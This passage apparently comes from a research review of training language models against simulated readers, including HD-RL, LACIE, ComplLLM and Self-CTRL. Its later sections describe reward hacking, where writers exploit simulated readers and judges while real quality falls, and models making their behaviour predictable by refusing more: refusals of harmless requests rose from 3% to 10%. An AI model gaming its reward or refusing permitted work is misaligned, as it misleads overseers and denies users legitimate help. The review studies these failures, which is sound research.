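Human decisions had an overall advantage of 8.6 percentage points over synthetic ones, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Most of the advantage comes from AI posts, where the gap is 12.5 points. The gap on human posts is 4.8 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). HD-RL was the only method whose readers clearly did better than chance on AI posts.

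The writer trained on its own verdicts recognised AI posts well, with 85.7% of its verdicts correct, but its lists conveyed little of this ability to readers. In one published example, GPT-5.4 wrote a post in which a student asks for help building a processor. This writer listed "emotional vulnerability" and conversational filler as features to look for, though most people would take them as signs of a human author. The HD-RL list for the same post includes "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smooth, structured sentences.

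### Why the synthetic reader served people worse

For the synthetic version, Qwen 3.6 took the participant's role and made 21,263 decisions. The researchers fitted the same kind of networks to these decisions and trained the writer in the same way. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, 25 percentage points more often than people, and was far more consistent. Its most common answer to a given post and list accounted for 95.3% of its decisions on average, compared with 72.9% for people.

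Shu and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs to spot AI text. If so, a list makes little difference to its choices, and they are weak evidence of which lists help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the synthetic reader is right 97% of the time with one list and 95% with another. The log reward differs by only 0.02, compared with 0.56 between lists with which people are right 65% and 37% of the time. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the first difference can affect the writer's training as much as the second, even if it reflects only a quirk of Qwen's.

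The synthetic reader may also respond differently than people do to the same list. A list that mentions slang and filler might lead Qwen to classify the text as an imitation of casual writing, while a person takes the slang as proof of a human author. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations, but refitting the synthetic reader without the lists could. If the refitted reader predicted Qwen's decisions almost as well, the lists could not have affected those decisions much.

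The networks fitted Qwen's decisions much more closely than people's, with a log loss (the negative of the log score) of 0.13 compared with 0.50. Each simulated reader was measured against its own source of decisions, so a developer who chose between the two by log loss would have picked the one that trained the worse writer.

Other researchers have found the same bias towards correct answers. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports that Aher and co-workers reproduced classic experiments with simulated participants and found a "hyper-accuracy distortion". *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a language model predicting that most simulated participants would answer all ten questions correctly. The bias may be stronger in more capable models. According to *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), Kitadai and co-workers found that simulated participants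 with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people did.

However, the synthetic reader in this comparison was weak. Shu and colleagues describe the model as acting like a human decision-maker, but in the prompt they print, they ask it only for a decision about the text. They don't tell it to answer as an ordinary person would or to make the mistakes that people make. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that failures to reproduce human behaviour vary with the model and the set-up, so a better prompt might have narrowed the 8.6-point gap.

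### Better role-play and larger models

Better prompts helped somewhat in a separate experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chat assistants with simulated users and changed only the simulator. In the simplest version, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user. A second version began each conversation with a real person's first message, and a third told the model what kind of person to be, such as an impatient one. For the last version, they fine-tuned the same Qwen model on real users' messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations.

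They compared the trained assistants with the original one on 1,024 held-out requests from real users, with AI models as judges.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a described personality | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Using a newer 32-billion-parameter model for the role-play with personalities did not significantly raise the win rate (63.3%). Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a typical user, while a larger model trained on human data captures that data better.

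They also had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the original 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8), and the one trained with simple role-play 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

This result, from a different task and research group, supports fitting simulators to human behaviour. But it measures which response people preferred, not whether the assistant led them to the truth, and AI judges supplied the reward during training. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar advantage, though the same reservation applies to what its test measured. Agents trained with a 9-billion-parameter simulator built from human conversations did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user. This held for all nine simulated users that were not used in training, but all nine were models.

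Role-playing models also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative and more uniform than people and gave more positive feedback, so agents succeeded more often with them. These overly helpful simulated users, like the overly skilled synthetic reader in the authorship task, made things easier for the model being trained than people would have.

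### How accurate is the human-fitted reader?

The human-fitted reader correctly predicted 71.0% of choices on posts held out from its training. Shu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 72.9% and conclude that it performs very well. They calculated the ceiling by predicting that everyone who saw a given post and list would choose the answer most of them gave.

That calculation is unreliable with so few decisions. Each pairing of a post and a list had 3.9 on average. If four people each flipped a fair coin, the flips would split 2–2 with probability 6/16, 3–1 with probability 8/16, and 4–0 with probability 2/16. The average share in the majority would be

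$$\tfrac{6}{16}\times 0.5+\tfrac{8}{16}\times 0.75+\tfrac{2}{16}\times 1 = 0.69 .$$

So a ceiling of 72.9% is only four points above what pure noise would produce.

It is also too low to be consistent with the other figure. If someone could predict 71% of new decisions, the majority share among four decisions would average at least 75%. The Brier scores are inconsistent in the same way. For a pairing where a fraction $p$ of people answer "AI", the lowest achievable Brier score is $p(1-p)$. An estimate from the observed share among $n$ people averages only $(1-1/n)\,p(1-p)$, which is about three quarters of the true value here. The reported minimum of 0.17 therefore corresponds to a true minimum of about 0.23, yet the simulated reader scored 0.18 on held-out posts. A forecast can beat the true minimum only by luck, which is unlikely over about 4,000 held-out decisions.

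One possible explanation is that the researchers scored the simulated reader on the majority's choice for each pairing. The appendix's formulas appear to use one target action per pairing, and a majority's choice is easier to predict than an individual's. If so, 71.0% and 72.9% measure different things. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that the simulated reader is nearly perfect.

The better evidence comes from a version of the simulated reader fitted without the lists. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.8%, and log loss rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Always predicting "human" would have been about as accurate as this version, because people gave that answer about 60% of the time. Nearly all of the original reader's accuracy beyond that level therefore came from the lists. Training needs the information in the lists because the algorithm compares lists for the same post.

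The same data would allow a closer check, which the researchers don't report. Each post had two lists, so they could test how often the simulated reader picks the list that led more people to the right answer. With four noisy decisions per list, the result for any one post would be uncertain, but the average over the roughly 540 held-out posts would show whether the reward ranks lists correctly.

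### A verdict in the wording

The simulated reader could have achieved much of this accuracy by noticing which way a list leans. The trained writer could likewise have produced about the same result on AI posts just by learning to lean the right way. Before any training, people who happened to see an AI-leaning list for an AI post were right 65.3% of the time. With the HD-RL lists, the unadjusted accuracy on AI posts was 63.0%.

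The published HD-RL lists for AI posts also contain words that the researchers had identified as suggesting an AI author. The list for the student's post, for example, includes "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured". The paper doesn't report a count of such words across all the trained writer's lists, although the researchers had already built a tool to count them.

A list whose wording leans toward the right answer has some value, since readers do end up with better answers. But a hint in the wording is a poor way to convey a verdict, because it gives no probability and readers may not notice that it is steering them. Someone who always followed the verdicts of the writer trained on correctness would be right 85.7% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than people were with HD-RL. People might not follow a bare verdict every time, and Shu and colleagues had reasons for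 withholding it. Testing a group that saw only the verdict, or the verdict with a probability, would have shown how withholding the verdict affects readers' accuracy.

### What the test did not compare

The test also had no group that judged the posts without a list, so it can't show how much the HD-RL lists helped compared with no list. The 51.3% from the earlier data collection can't serve as that baseline, because those people had lists too, and many of the lists supported the wrong answer. With GPT-5.4's lists, people recognised only 37% of AI posts, and they might have done better without a list.

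Earlier research gives only a rough idea of how well people recognise AI-generated content unaided. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, and 17 of them reported no confidence that people do better than chance. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that while non-experts were close to chance on full-length articles, five experts were highly accurate. Because the website collected no information about its volunteers, nobody knows which kind of reader the simulated reader represents.

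Feedback can also raise accuracy without any explanation. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and judged which was which. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.4 to 67.8), compared with 55.4% (52.0 to 58.7) for those who learned their results only at the end. These percentages aren't directly comparable with HD-RL's 63.7%, because seeing two texts side by side makes the task easier.

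A group without lists is still necessary because people can improve with feedback and practice. Volunteers in the data collection learned the answer after every decision, and accuracy in the final test rose with practice by about two points over ten decisions. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the differences between the four groups, because people in each group made between 10 and 12 decisions on average, but it could account for part of the 63.7%.

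If each of the 693 people had been equally likely to join each group, about 173 would have joined each. The groups actually ranged from 119 to 230 people, and the probability of such an uneven split by chance is less than one in a billion. Shu and colleagues attribute the sizes to random assignment but don't say whether the probabilities were equal. Unequal probabilities would not be a problem. It would be more serious if people left before their first decision because they disliked the lists, since those who stayed would then differ between groups. A count of everyone assigned to each group, including those who made no decisions, would show whether this happened.

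The difference between the human and synthetic versions remains despite these gaps, since both versions started from the same model and gave readers a list in the same format. But the gaps make it unclear whether a developer should use trained lists for this task at all.

### When human decisions are worth collecting

A developer might hope to collect a few human decisions and supplement them with many synthetic ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review statistical methods for doing this without importing the model's bias. One method collects both human and model answers on $n$ shared cases and model answers alone on a larger set of $N$ cases, then estimates the human average as

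$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\,(\bar f_n - \bar f_N).$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are the model's averages on the two sets, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the model. Suppose people are right on 51% of the shared posts, while the model is right on 76% of them and on 78% of the larger set. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 51% + (78% − 76%) = 53%, because the model's advantage over people cancels out and only the difference between its results on the two sets remains.

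The method has saved little human data. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas helped only as much as collecting at most 1,275 more human decisions. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to correct the model still needs the model. Another limitation is that the method estimates averages, while a training reward needs a prediction for each new list.

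A small pilot can show whether a synthetic reader is badly wrong. With 200 human decisions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, so the difference between 51.3% and 76.4% would have been obvious. The developer could collect another 200 human decisions on AI posts, half with lists that lean towards AI and half with lists that lean towards a human author. The difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a shift as large as the 28 points in the recorded decisions. The developer could then check whether the synthetic reader's decisions shift as much. A synthetic reader that passed this pilot might still not rank subtler differences as people do.

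Human data seems to help most when the model can do the task much better than its readers, or when the effect of a text depends on how people interpret suggestive wording. It helps less when the text's conclusion is explicit. Band and colleagues got similar results from Claude and from people who took each paragraph literally, partly because many of the hedges were percentages. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between simulators on mathematics and coding requests. They think the result on these requests depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem.

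Nobody yet knows how much human data this method needs. Shu and colleagues fitted their simulated reader to all 21,263 decisions and don't report results for smaller samples, such as 2,000 or 5,000. Others could use the released dataset to find out, though each simulated reader fitted to less data would need its own test with people.

The decision data may also need updating. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as training changes the model it interacts with. HD-RL's simulated reader learned from lists by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, then scored lists by a Qwen writer that kept changing. Before a second round of training, the researchers could refit the simulated reader using the 2,488 decisions about the Qwen writer's lists from the final test.

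## Rewarding added value, justified acceptance and predictions of the model itself

Band and colleagues had readers forecast an answer, and Shu and colleagues had them choose one. Three other methods keep a similar training loop but give the reader different tasks. In ComplLLM, the reader tries to improve on an existing recommendation. In LACIE, it accepts or rejects an answer, and in Self-CTRL, it predicts what the writer will do.

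### Improving on a recommendation

A clinician who already has a risk score from a vision model gains nothing from a text that repeats what the score reflects. Guo and colleagues therefore reward the writer for complementary information value, the amount by which its text improves the best decision available from the recommendation alone. Let $r$ be the recommendation, $s$ the findings that the writer selects from a longer document, and $U(d,y)$ the payoff from decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$. The value is

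$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,y)\mid s,r]\Bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,y)\mid r]\Bigr].$$

As an invented example, suppose the vision model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of heart dysfunction, and 30% of them do have it. A clinician who must answer yes or no does best by always answering no, and is right 70% of the time. The radiology reports mention fluid around the lungs for a quarter of these patients, of whom 72% have the dysfunction, compared with 16% of the rest. With this finding, the clinician does best by answering yes for the patients with fluid and no for the others, which is right in $0.25\times0.72+0.75\times0.84=81\%$ of cases, an improvement of 11 percentage points.

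A finding can predict the outcome and still have no value. An enlarged heart may be a strong sign of dysfunction among patients in general, but if the vision model has already taken it into account, 30% of the patients in this group have the dysfunction whether or not their heart is enlarged. A finding also has no value if it changes the probability without changing the decision, as in the earlier example of the doctor's treatments, so the value depends on the payoffs the developer chooses.

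The measure of added value comes from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also reports an experiment in which an AI model with more added value helped people more. The measure assumes a reader who knows all the relevant rates and uses them perfectly, so it is an upper limit on what a real reader could gain.

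Training uses a statistical model in place of a simulated person:

1. Qwen3-8B lists the findings in every document. The researchers keep the common ones and have the model mark which of them appear in each document.
2. A regression estimates the probability of the outcome from the findings and the recommendation.
3. For each training case, a program selects the smallest set of findings that would most have improved the decision, or no findings if none would have helped.
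4. The researchers fine-tune another copy of Qwen3-8B to produce these selections.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards each selection in proportion to its gain. The writer gets 1 for correctly listing nothing and 0 for listing a finding that is not in the document.

Giving an unsupported finding a zero has an advantage over scoring only the reader's forecast, because it directly penalises invented evidence. The algorithm is GRPO without division by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion this division can cause.

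A drawback of step 3 is that the program uses the outcome to select findings, so it leaves out true ones that would have pointed the wrong way in that case. The writer isn't given the outcome, but it could learn to predict it and mention only the findings that support its prediction. Its choice of findings would then convey that prediction without stating it, much as the wording of HD-RL's lists may do.

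### Results on three tasks

The first test has a known solution. A formula generates outcomes from labels for radiology reports, and the recommender does not receive two of those labels, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The trained writer should report these two when they are present. Training raised the model's score for doing so, which combines precision and recall, from 0.42 to 0.67.

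They then applied the method to three real datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of the recommendation plus the gains from all statistically significant findings.

| Recommendation | Document | Outcome | Accuracy of the recommendation | With the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model's risk score from a chest X-ray | Radiology report | Heart dysfunction, according to blood tests | 81.9% | 83.9% |
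| Toxicity label from one demographic group of raters | Conversation with a chatbot | Majority label from all raters | 84.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdict on a scientific paper | Human reviews of the paper | The conference's decision | 62.7% | 69.2% |

HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for predictive features of a text without considering the recommendation, reached 83.1%, 85.4% and 64.9%. Prompting the untrained model added nothing on the second and third tasks. The gains from training were modest, and largest where the recommendation was weakest. Most of the gains came from the fine-tuning in step 4, since leaving out reinforcement learning made the results only slightly worse.

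Filtering out uncommon findings barely reduced average accuracy. On the X-ray task, including the 30 excluded findings would have raised it by an estimated 0.1 percentage points. But leaving out a rare but dangerous sign would hardly change an average over thousands of cases, so this small difference doesn't show that the filter is safe for the few patients who have one of the excluded findings.

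The method also requires retraining the writer when the recommender changes. If a hospital replaced its vision model with one that detects fluid around the lungs, a writer trained with the old model would keep reporting the fluid even though the new model's score already reflects it.

### Findings compared with direct predictions

Guo and colleagues tested the second task on 232 people. Each person judged whether the last response in each of 28 conversations was toxic. They saw seven conversations under each of four conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct answer. In all four conditions, they saw the label from one group of raters.

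| Additional help | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% (46.0 to 53.9) |
| Features from HypotheSAEs | 48.0% (44.0 to 51.9) |
| A prediction of "toxic" or "not toxic" from a fine-tuned model | 48.2% (43.8 to 52.3) |
| ComplLLM's findings | 60.9% (56.7 to 65.1) |

The model that made the direct predictions could provide at least as much information as ComplLLM, but showing people its verdict didn't help them. This is useful evidence that an explanation can help when a verdict alone doesn't, because HD-RL's test had no group that saw only a verdict. How much the findings helped also varied considerably from person to person.

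But participants in every condition were much less accurate than the label they were shown. The label is right 84.7% of the time across the dataset, so on typical conversations they could have beaten all these results by copying it. Either the study used unusually difficult conversations or people overruled a good label, perhaps because the researchers presented the extra help as a way to catch labelling errors. The accuracy of the label and of the direct predictions on these conversations would show which is true. If both the label and the predictions were usually correct, the study mainly shows that people ignored them.

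The two kinds of help were also presented differently. With ComplLLM, people saw a named pattern such as "promotes violence", an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation, whereas the direct prediction was a single label with no probability or reason. A fairer comparison would give the prediction the same amount of supporting text, or show people how often it had been right. "Accuracy" here means agreement with most raters, because the outcome was a majority opinion.

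For the medical task, Guo and colleagues interviewed a cardiologist and an internist about six cases in total. Both thought the findings mostly agreed with their own knowledge and liked the idea. The cardiologist noticed that the writer had missed one patient's history of heart problems. Nobody measured whether the findings improved clinical decisions.

On the paper-reviewing task, a language model acting as the reader correctly predicted 76.6% of the conference's decisions from the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had the findings. The findings came from reviews it had already read, so they contained no new facts. They helped by showing which comments had mattered in past decisions. An ideal reader would already know this, but people and language models may not.

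### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, reward a writer when readers accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. They call the writer a speaker and the simulated reader a listener. The method has five steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with instructions to convey how confident it is and why.
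2. A program extracts the short answer from each response and checks it against the known one.
3. A second copy of Mistral-7B plays the reader. Its instructions are to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and to accept an answer only if it sounds confident.
4. The researchers rank the responses to each question. A right answer that the reader accepts and a wrong one that it rejects tie for first, followed by a right answer that it rejects. A wrong answer that it accepts comes last.
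5. They train the writer on 13,785 pairs of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

DPO needs no separate reward model and, in this case, no new responses during training. The simulated reader judges only responses from the starting model, so the writer has less opportunity to discover the reader's mistakes than it would in reinforcement learning.

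The instruction to ignore prior knowledge didn't work well by itself. When the writer and reader were the same model, the reader accepted most responses. The researchers therefore replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, so that the reader judged mainly the phrasing. For example, the reader should accept "I'm 100% sure that [ANSWER REMOVED] wrote Paradise Lost" but reject a random guess.

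The ranking gives the writer a reason to hedge when it's probably wrong, but measures confidence only coarsely. In the human test, the researchers gave one point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and deducted one for accepting a wrong answer and half for rejecting a right one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, accepting earns $2p-1$ points on average and rejecting $1-1.5p$, so accepting is better when $p$ is above 57%. The reader should therefore accept both a 60% answer and a 95% one, and gains nothing from a text that distinguishes them. A log score on the reader's forecast would reward the distinction.

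### LACIE's results in 2024

Training with the simulated reader made right and wrong answers much easier to tell apart. For Mistral-7B, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher acceptance probability than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 54% to 74%, where 50% means that the reader can't separate them. Training the model to prefer correct answers without regard to the reader gave 58%. For the larger Llama3-70B, training with the simulated reader raised the chance from 53% to 80%.

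The trained Mistral-7B also declined to answer 25.3% of the questions, up from 0.8%, although every response in its training pairs contained an answer. It mostly declined harder questions. The original model was right on 33% of the questions the trained one declined and on 62% of those it answered. Still, overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, while accuracy on the answered questions hardly changed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe this as trading recall for precision, since readers accept fewer wrong answers but also receive fewer right ones.

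The researchers tested the original and trained versions of Mistral-7B with people, using 100 questions and presenting each response as from a teammate in a trivia game. Five annotators took part after passing a qualifying test. The researchers excluded responses to questions whose answers the annotators already knew, which left 79 responses from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

| Writer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
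|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 32 of 42 | 31 of 37 |
| After LACIE | 17 of 41 | 30 of 37 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by about 35 percentage points, which is a large effect. The standard error would be about 10 points if the judgments were independent, but judgments by the same five people aren't fully independent. The researchers also chose questions to cover the full range of the simulated reader's scores, so these percentages don't describe ordinary trivia questions. If the trained model's 41 wrong answers include replies such as "I don't know", part of the improvement came from those replies, which gave people no answer to accept.

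The effects of training carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A judge model rated 55% of the trained writer's answers truthful, compared with 27% before training, but the share it rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

The method's main weakness is that it rewards the right tone without checking the reasons behind it. The original model often supported its answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. If an answer is correct and such a memory makes the reader accept it, the response ranks first. After training, the writer included more detail and sometimes sounded condescending. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly with 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that users may find this annoying.

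Later methods have changed both the reader and the way the writer conveys confidence. HD-RL fits its simulated reader to recorded human choices instead of asking a model to imagine knowing nothing. LoVeC puts a number after each sentence, so readers don't have to infer confidence from tone. Hase later worked with Potts on training models' explanations of their own reasoning, in *Counterfactual simulation training for chain-of-thought faithfulness* (2026). LACIE's human result comes from a 2024 experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, which would need to be repeated before anyone assumed that current models gain as much.

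### Predicting what the model itself will do

Text can also help readers predict the behaviour of the model that wrote it. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) trains a language model to describe how it behaves by rewarding descriptions that fit what it does. The standard is simulatability, under which an explanation is good if it lets someone else predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model might accurately report that it refuses any request containing the word "bomb". The policy would be silly, but the report would tell users when to expect a refusal.

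Let $e$ be the model's account of itself, written in answer to a question $m$, and let $b$ be its behaviour on a particular request $x$. The model produces each without seeing the other. A function $\phi(e,b)$ scores how well they fit, and training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\phi(e,b)\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi(b\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(e\mid m)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term makes behaviour that fits the account more likely, and the second makes accounts that fit the behaviour more likely. Developers can use only the first (behaviour training), only the second (explanation training), or a mixture.

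The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and a probability of heads between 10% and 90%. Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of flips for every coin. For half the coins, they also taught it to state the probability. They then applied explanation training to 40 of the remaining 50 and kept 10 for testing.

If the model writes $h$ heads and $t$ tails and states a probability $p$, the reward is

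$$\phi=\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

This is the log score, averaged over the model's own flips. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, stating 70% earns −0.61, stating 50% earns −0.69, and stating 90% earns −0.76. The statement is itself the forecast, so no reader can misinterpret it, and averaging over 100 flips removes most of the luck of scoring a single event.

The researchers compared each stated probability with the share of heads in the model's flips. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 minus the ratio of the statements' average squared error to the variance of those shares across coins. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving the average share for every coin. On the 10 test coins, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. If the flips matched the coins' true probabilities, the typical error fell from about 22 percentage points to about 15. A model that had been told the right probabilities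 for all the other coins reached 0.62 on the same test, so learning from its own flips worked about as well as direct teaching. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about its own behaviour, although the test was small, with only ten coins and one training run.

### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment concerned requests the model might refuse. Pres and colleagues sorted them into ten categories, such as requests involving personal information. For each category, the model described in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write, and under what conditions.

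A rule in ordinary language doesn't assign a probability to a response, so the researchers used eight copies of the same Llama model as judges, with instructions to favour different moral outlooks, such as maximising welfare or respecting duties. These judges should disagree more about a vague rule like "be safe" than about a precise one. The reward was their average confidence that the response complied with the rule.

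They had wanted the judges to predict the response from the rule, but the judges' probabilities varied too little to train on. They consider this change the method's biggest limitation. Many different responses can comply with a loose rule, so a high reward no longer means the rule predicts what the model will do.

In one published example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue, and the model writes it. Before training, the model's rule for questions about its identity and about human control over AI dealt with statements about its inner workings. After explanation training, the rule was to reject instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. All eight judges found the policy consistent with this rule, although they were instructed to reject a rule that was irrelevant to the request.

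For the headline result, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an outside auditor, read the model's rules and wrote new requests that the model should refuse under them. The model refused 36% of these before explanation training and 92% afterwards. It also complied with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. But once a rule lists only extreme harms, the auditor's requests concern those harms, and almost any safety-trained model would refuse them. Part of the increase may therefore come from rules that predict the model's behavior only in easier cases.

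A second test is more convincing because the requests didn't depend on the rules. Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without the model's account. Pres and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the account delivered:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the account}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

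Explanation training raised the added value of the model's account of itself from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini's accuracy without the account was about 73% both before and after training, so its accuracy with the account rose from about 71% to 95%. A narrow rule is useful here because it shows that the model will comply with most borderline requests. The account became more accurate, but it would still give a user little idea of why the model treats one category differently from another.

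### Changing the behaviour to fit the account

A model rewarded for describing its own behaviour accurately can increase its reward by making that behaviour more predictable. In the coin experiment, an accurate account receives a reward of −0.61 per flip for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, −0.33 at 90%, and 0 at 100%. A model free to change both its flips and its account could get the highest reward by making every coin land heads and reporting that. The same incentive leads a forecaster to prefer a self-confirming forecast of near certainty. Pres and colleagues blocked this shortcut by training only the account and penalising any drift in the flips.

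The equivalent for refusals is a model that refuses everything and says so. To prevent this, they added a judge that penalises refusals the rule doesn't require, and continued to train the model on ordinary instructions. Behaviour training then reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from real users from 3% or less to 10%.

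Behaviour training made the model safer, but it did not make the model's account more useful. Gemini predicted 78.5% of the trained model's decisions on the borderline requests without seeing the account, and the reported score of −0.29 implies that it predicted only about 72% with the account. The model had become more predictable by moving towards the caution anyone would expect, and its vague rules slightly misled Gemini. A model whose judge simply asked whether it endorsed its own responses became even more predictable, at 81.5%, with no stated rule in the reward.

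Mixing the two kinds of training gave intermediate results. Attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, and the account delivered 0.66 of the possible improvement. Developers who want to learn what a model already does should therefore hold its behaviour fixed. They should also report how well an auditor predicts without the account, because simpler behaviour can otherwise look like better self-knowledge. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may also discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

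The method also needs examples where each rule applies and examples where it doesn't. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule about refusals scored as well as a precise one, and explanation training barely made its decisions easier to predict. Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss rare behaviour for a similar reason, which limits its use for finding hidden faults. The auditor in these tests was always a model, so it is still unknown whether people could predict as well from the same accounts.

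| Method | Reader's task | Source of truth | Score | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplLLM | Improve on a recommendation | Blood tests, majority opinion or a conference's decision | Gain in the payoff of the best available decision | 232 people judging toxicity were right 60.9% of the time, against 49.8% without the findings; interviews with two physicians |
| LACIE | Accept or reject an answer | Known quiz answers | Ranking with accepted wrong answers last | Five annotators accepted 17 wrong answers instead of 32 |
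| Self-CTRL | Predict the model's behaviour | The model's own behaviour | Log score for coins; AI judges' verdicts on whether responses fit the rule for refusals | None |

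## When the text exploits the simulated reader

The writer's reward comes from a simulated reader, but developers care about the score real readers would get. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the two scores of a text $z$ differ by

$$G(z) = S(f_{\text{sim}}(x,z),\,y) - S(f_{\text{real}}(x,z),\,y),$$

where the second score is an average over people. Reward hacking here means raising the simulated score mainly by raising $G$. A gap that is the same for every text does no harm, because it cancels when the algorithm compares texts. The trouble comes from gaps that vary, since training favours the texts with the largest ones. A text that misleads people and the simulated reader equally has no gap at all, so it needs other remedies.

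### How selection widens the gap

As an invented example, suppose the real scores of a writer's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06. The simulated reader's errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and are independent of real quality. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of 0.10. If a developer keeps the text with the best simulated score, its real score is on average only 36% as far above average as its simulated score ($0.06^2/0.10^2$).

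Now suppose one text in a thousand contains a phrase that the simulated reader badly misreads. Such a text scores 0.6 above average with the simulated reader and 0.3 below average with people. The table gives the average advantage of the chosen text over a typical one.

| Texts to choose from | Simulated, no misread phrase | Real, no misread phrase | Simulated, with the phrase | Real, with the phrase |
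|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

Choosing from more texts still helps people if none contain the phrase, though less than the simulated score suggests. If one text in a thousand contains it, choosing from enough texts makes the selected text worse than average, because 63% of sets of 1,000 texts contain the phrase at least once. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure over many updates. Band and colleagues' surrogate read about 768,000 paragraphs, enough for a one-in-a-thousand phrase to appear hundreds of times.

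This pattern of rise and fall has been known for some years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, and found it both when choosing the best of many texts and in reinforcement learning. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

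$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. The whole gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Developers can't easily predict where the peak will be. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

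The problem also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of real quality. LACIE's use of DPO therefore protects it less than it might seem to.

### A 2026 experiment with language-model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. The open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold standard and scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then trained three small writers against those judges.

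Most writers trained against judges that gave a score immediately eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the gold standard fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell.

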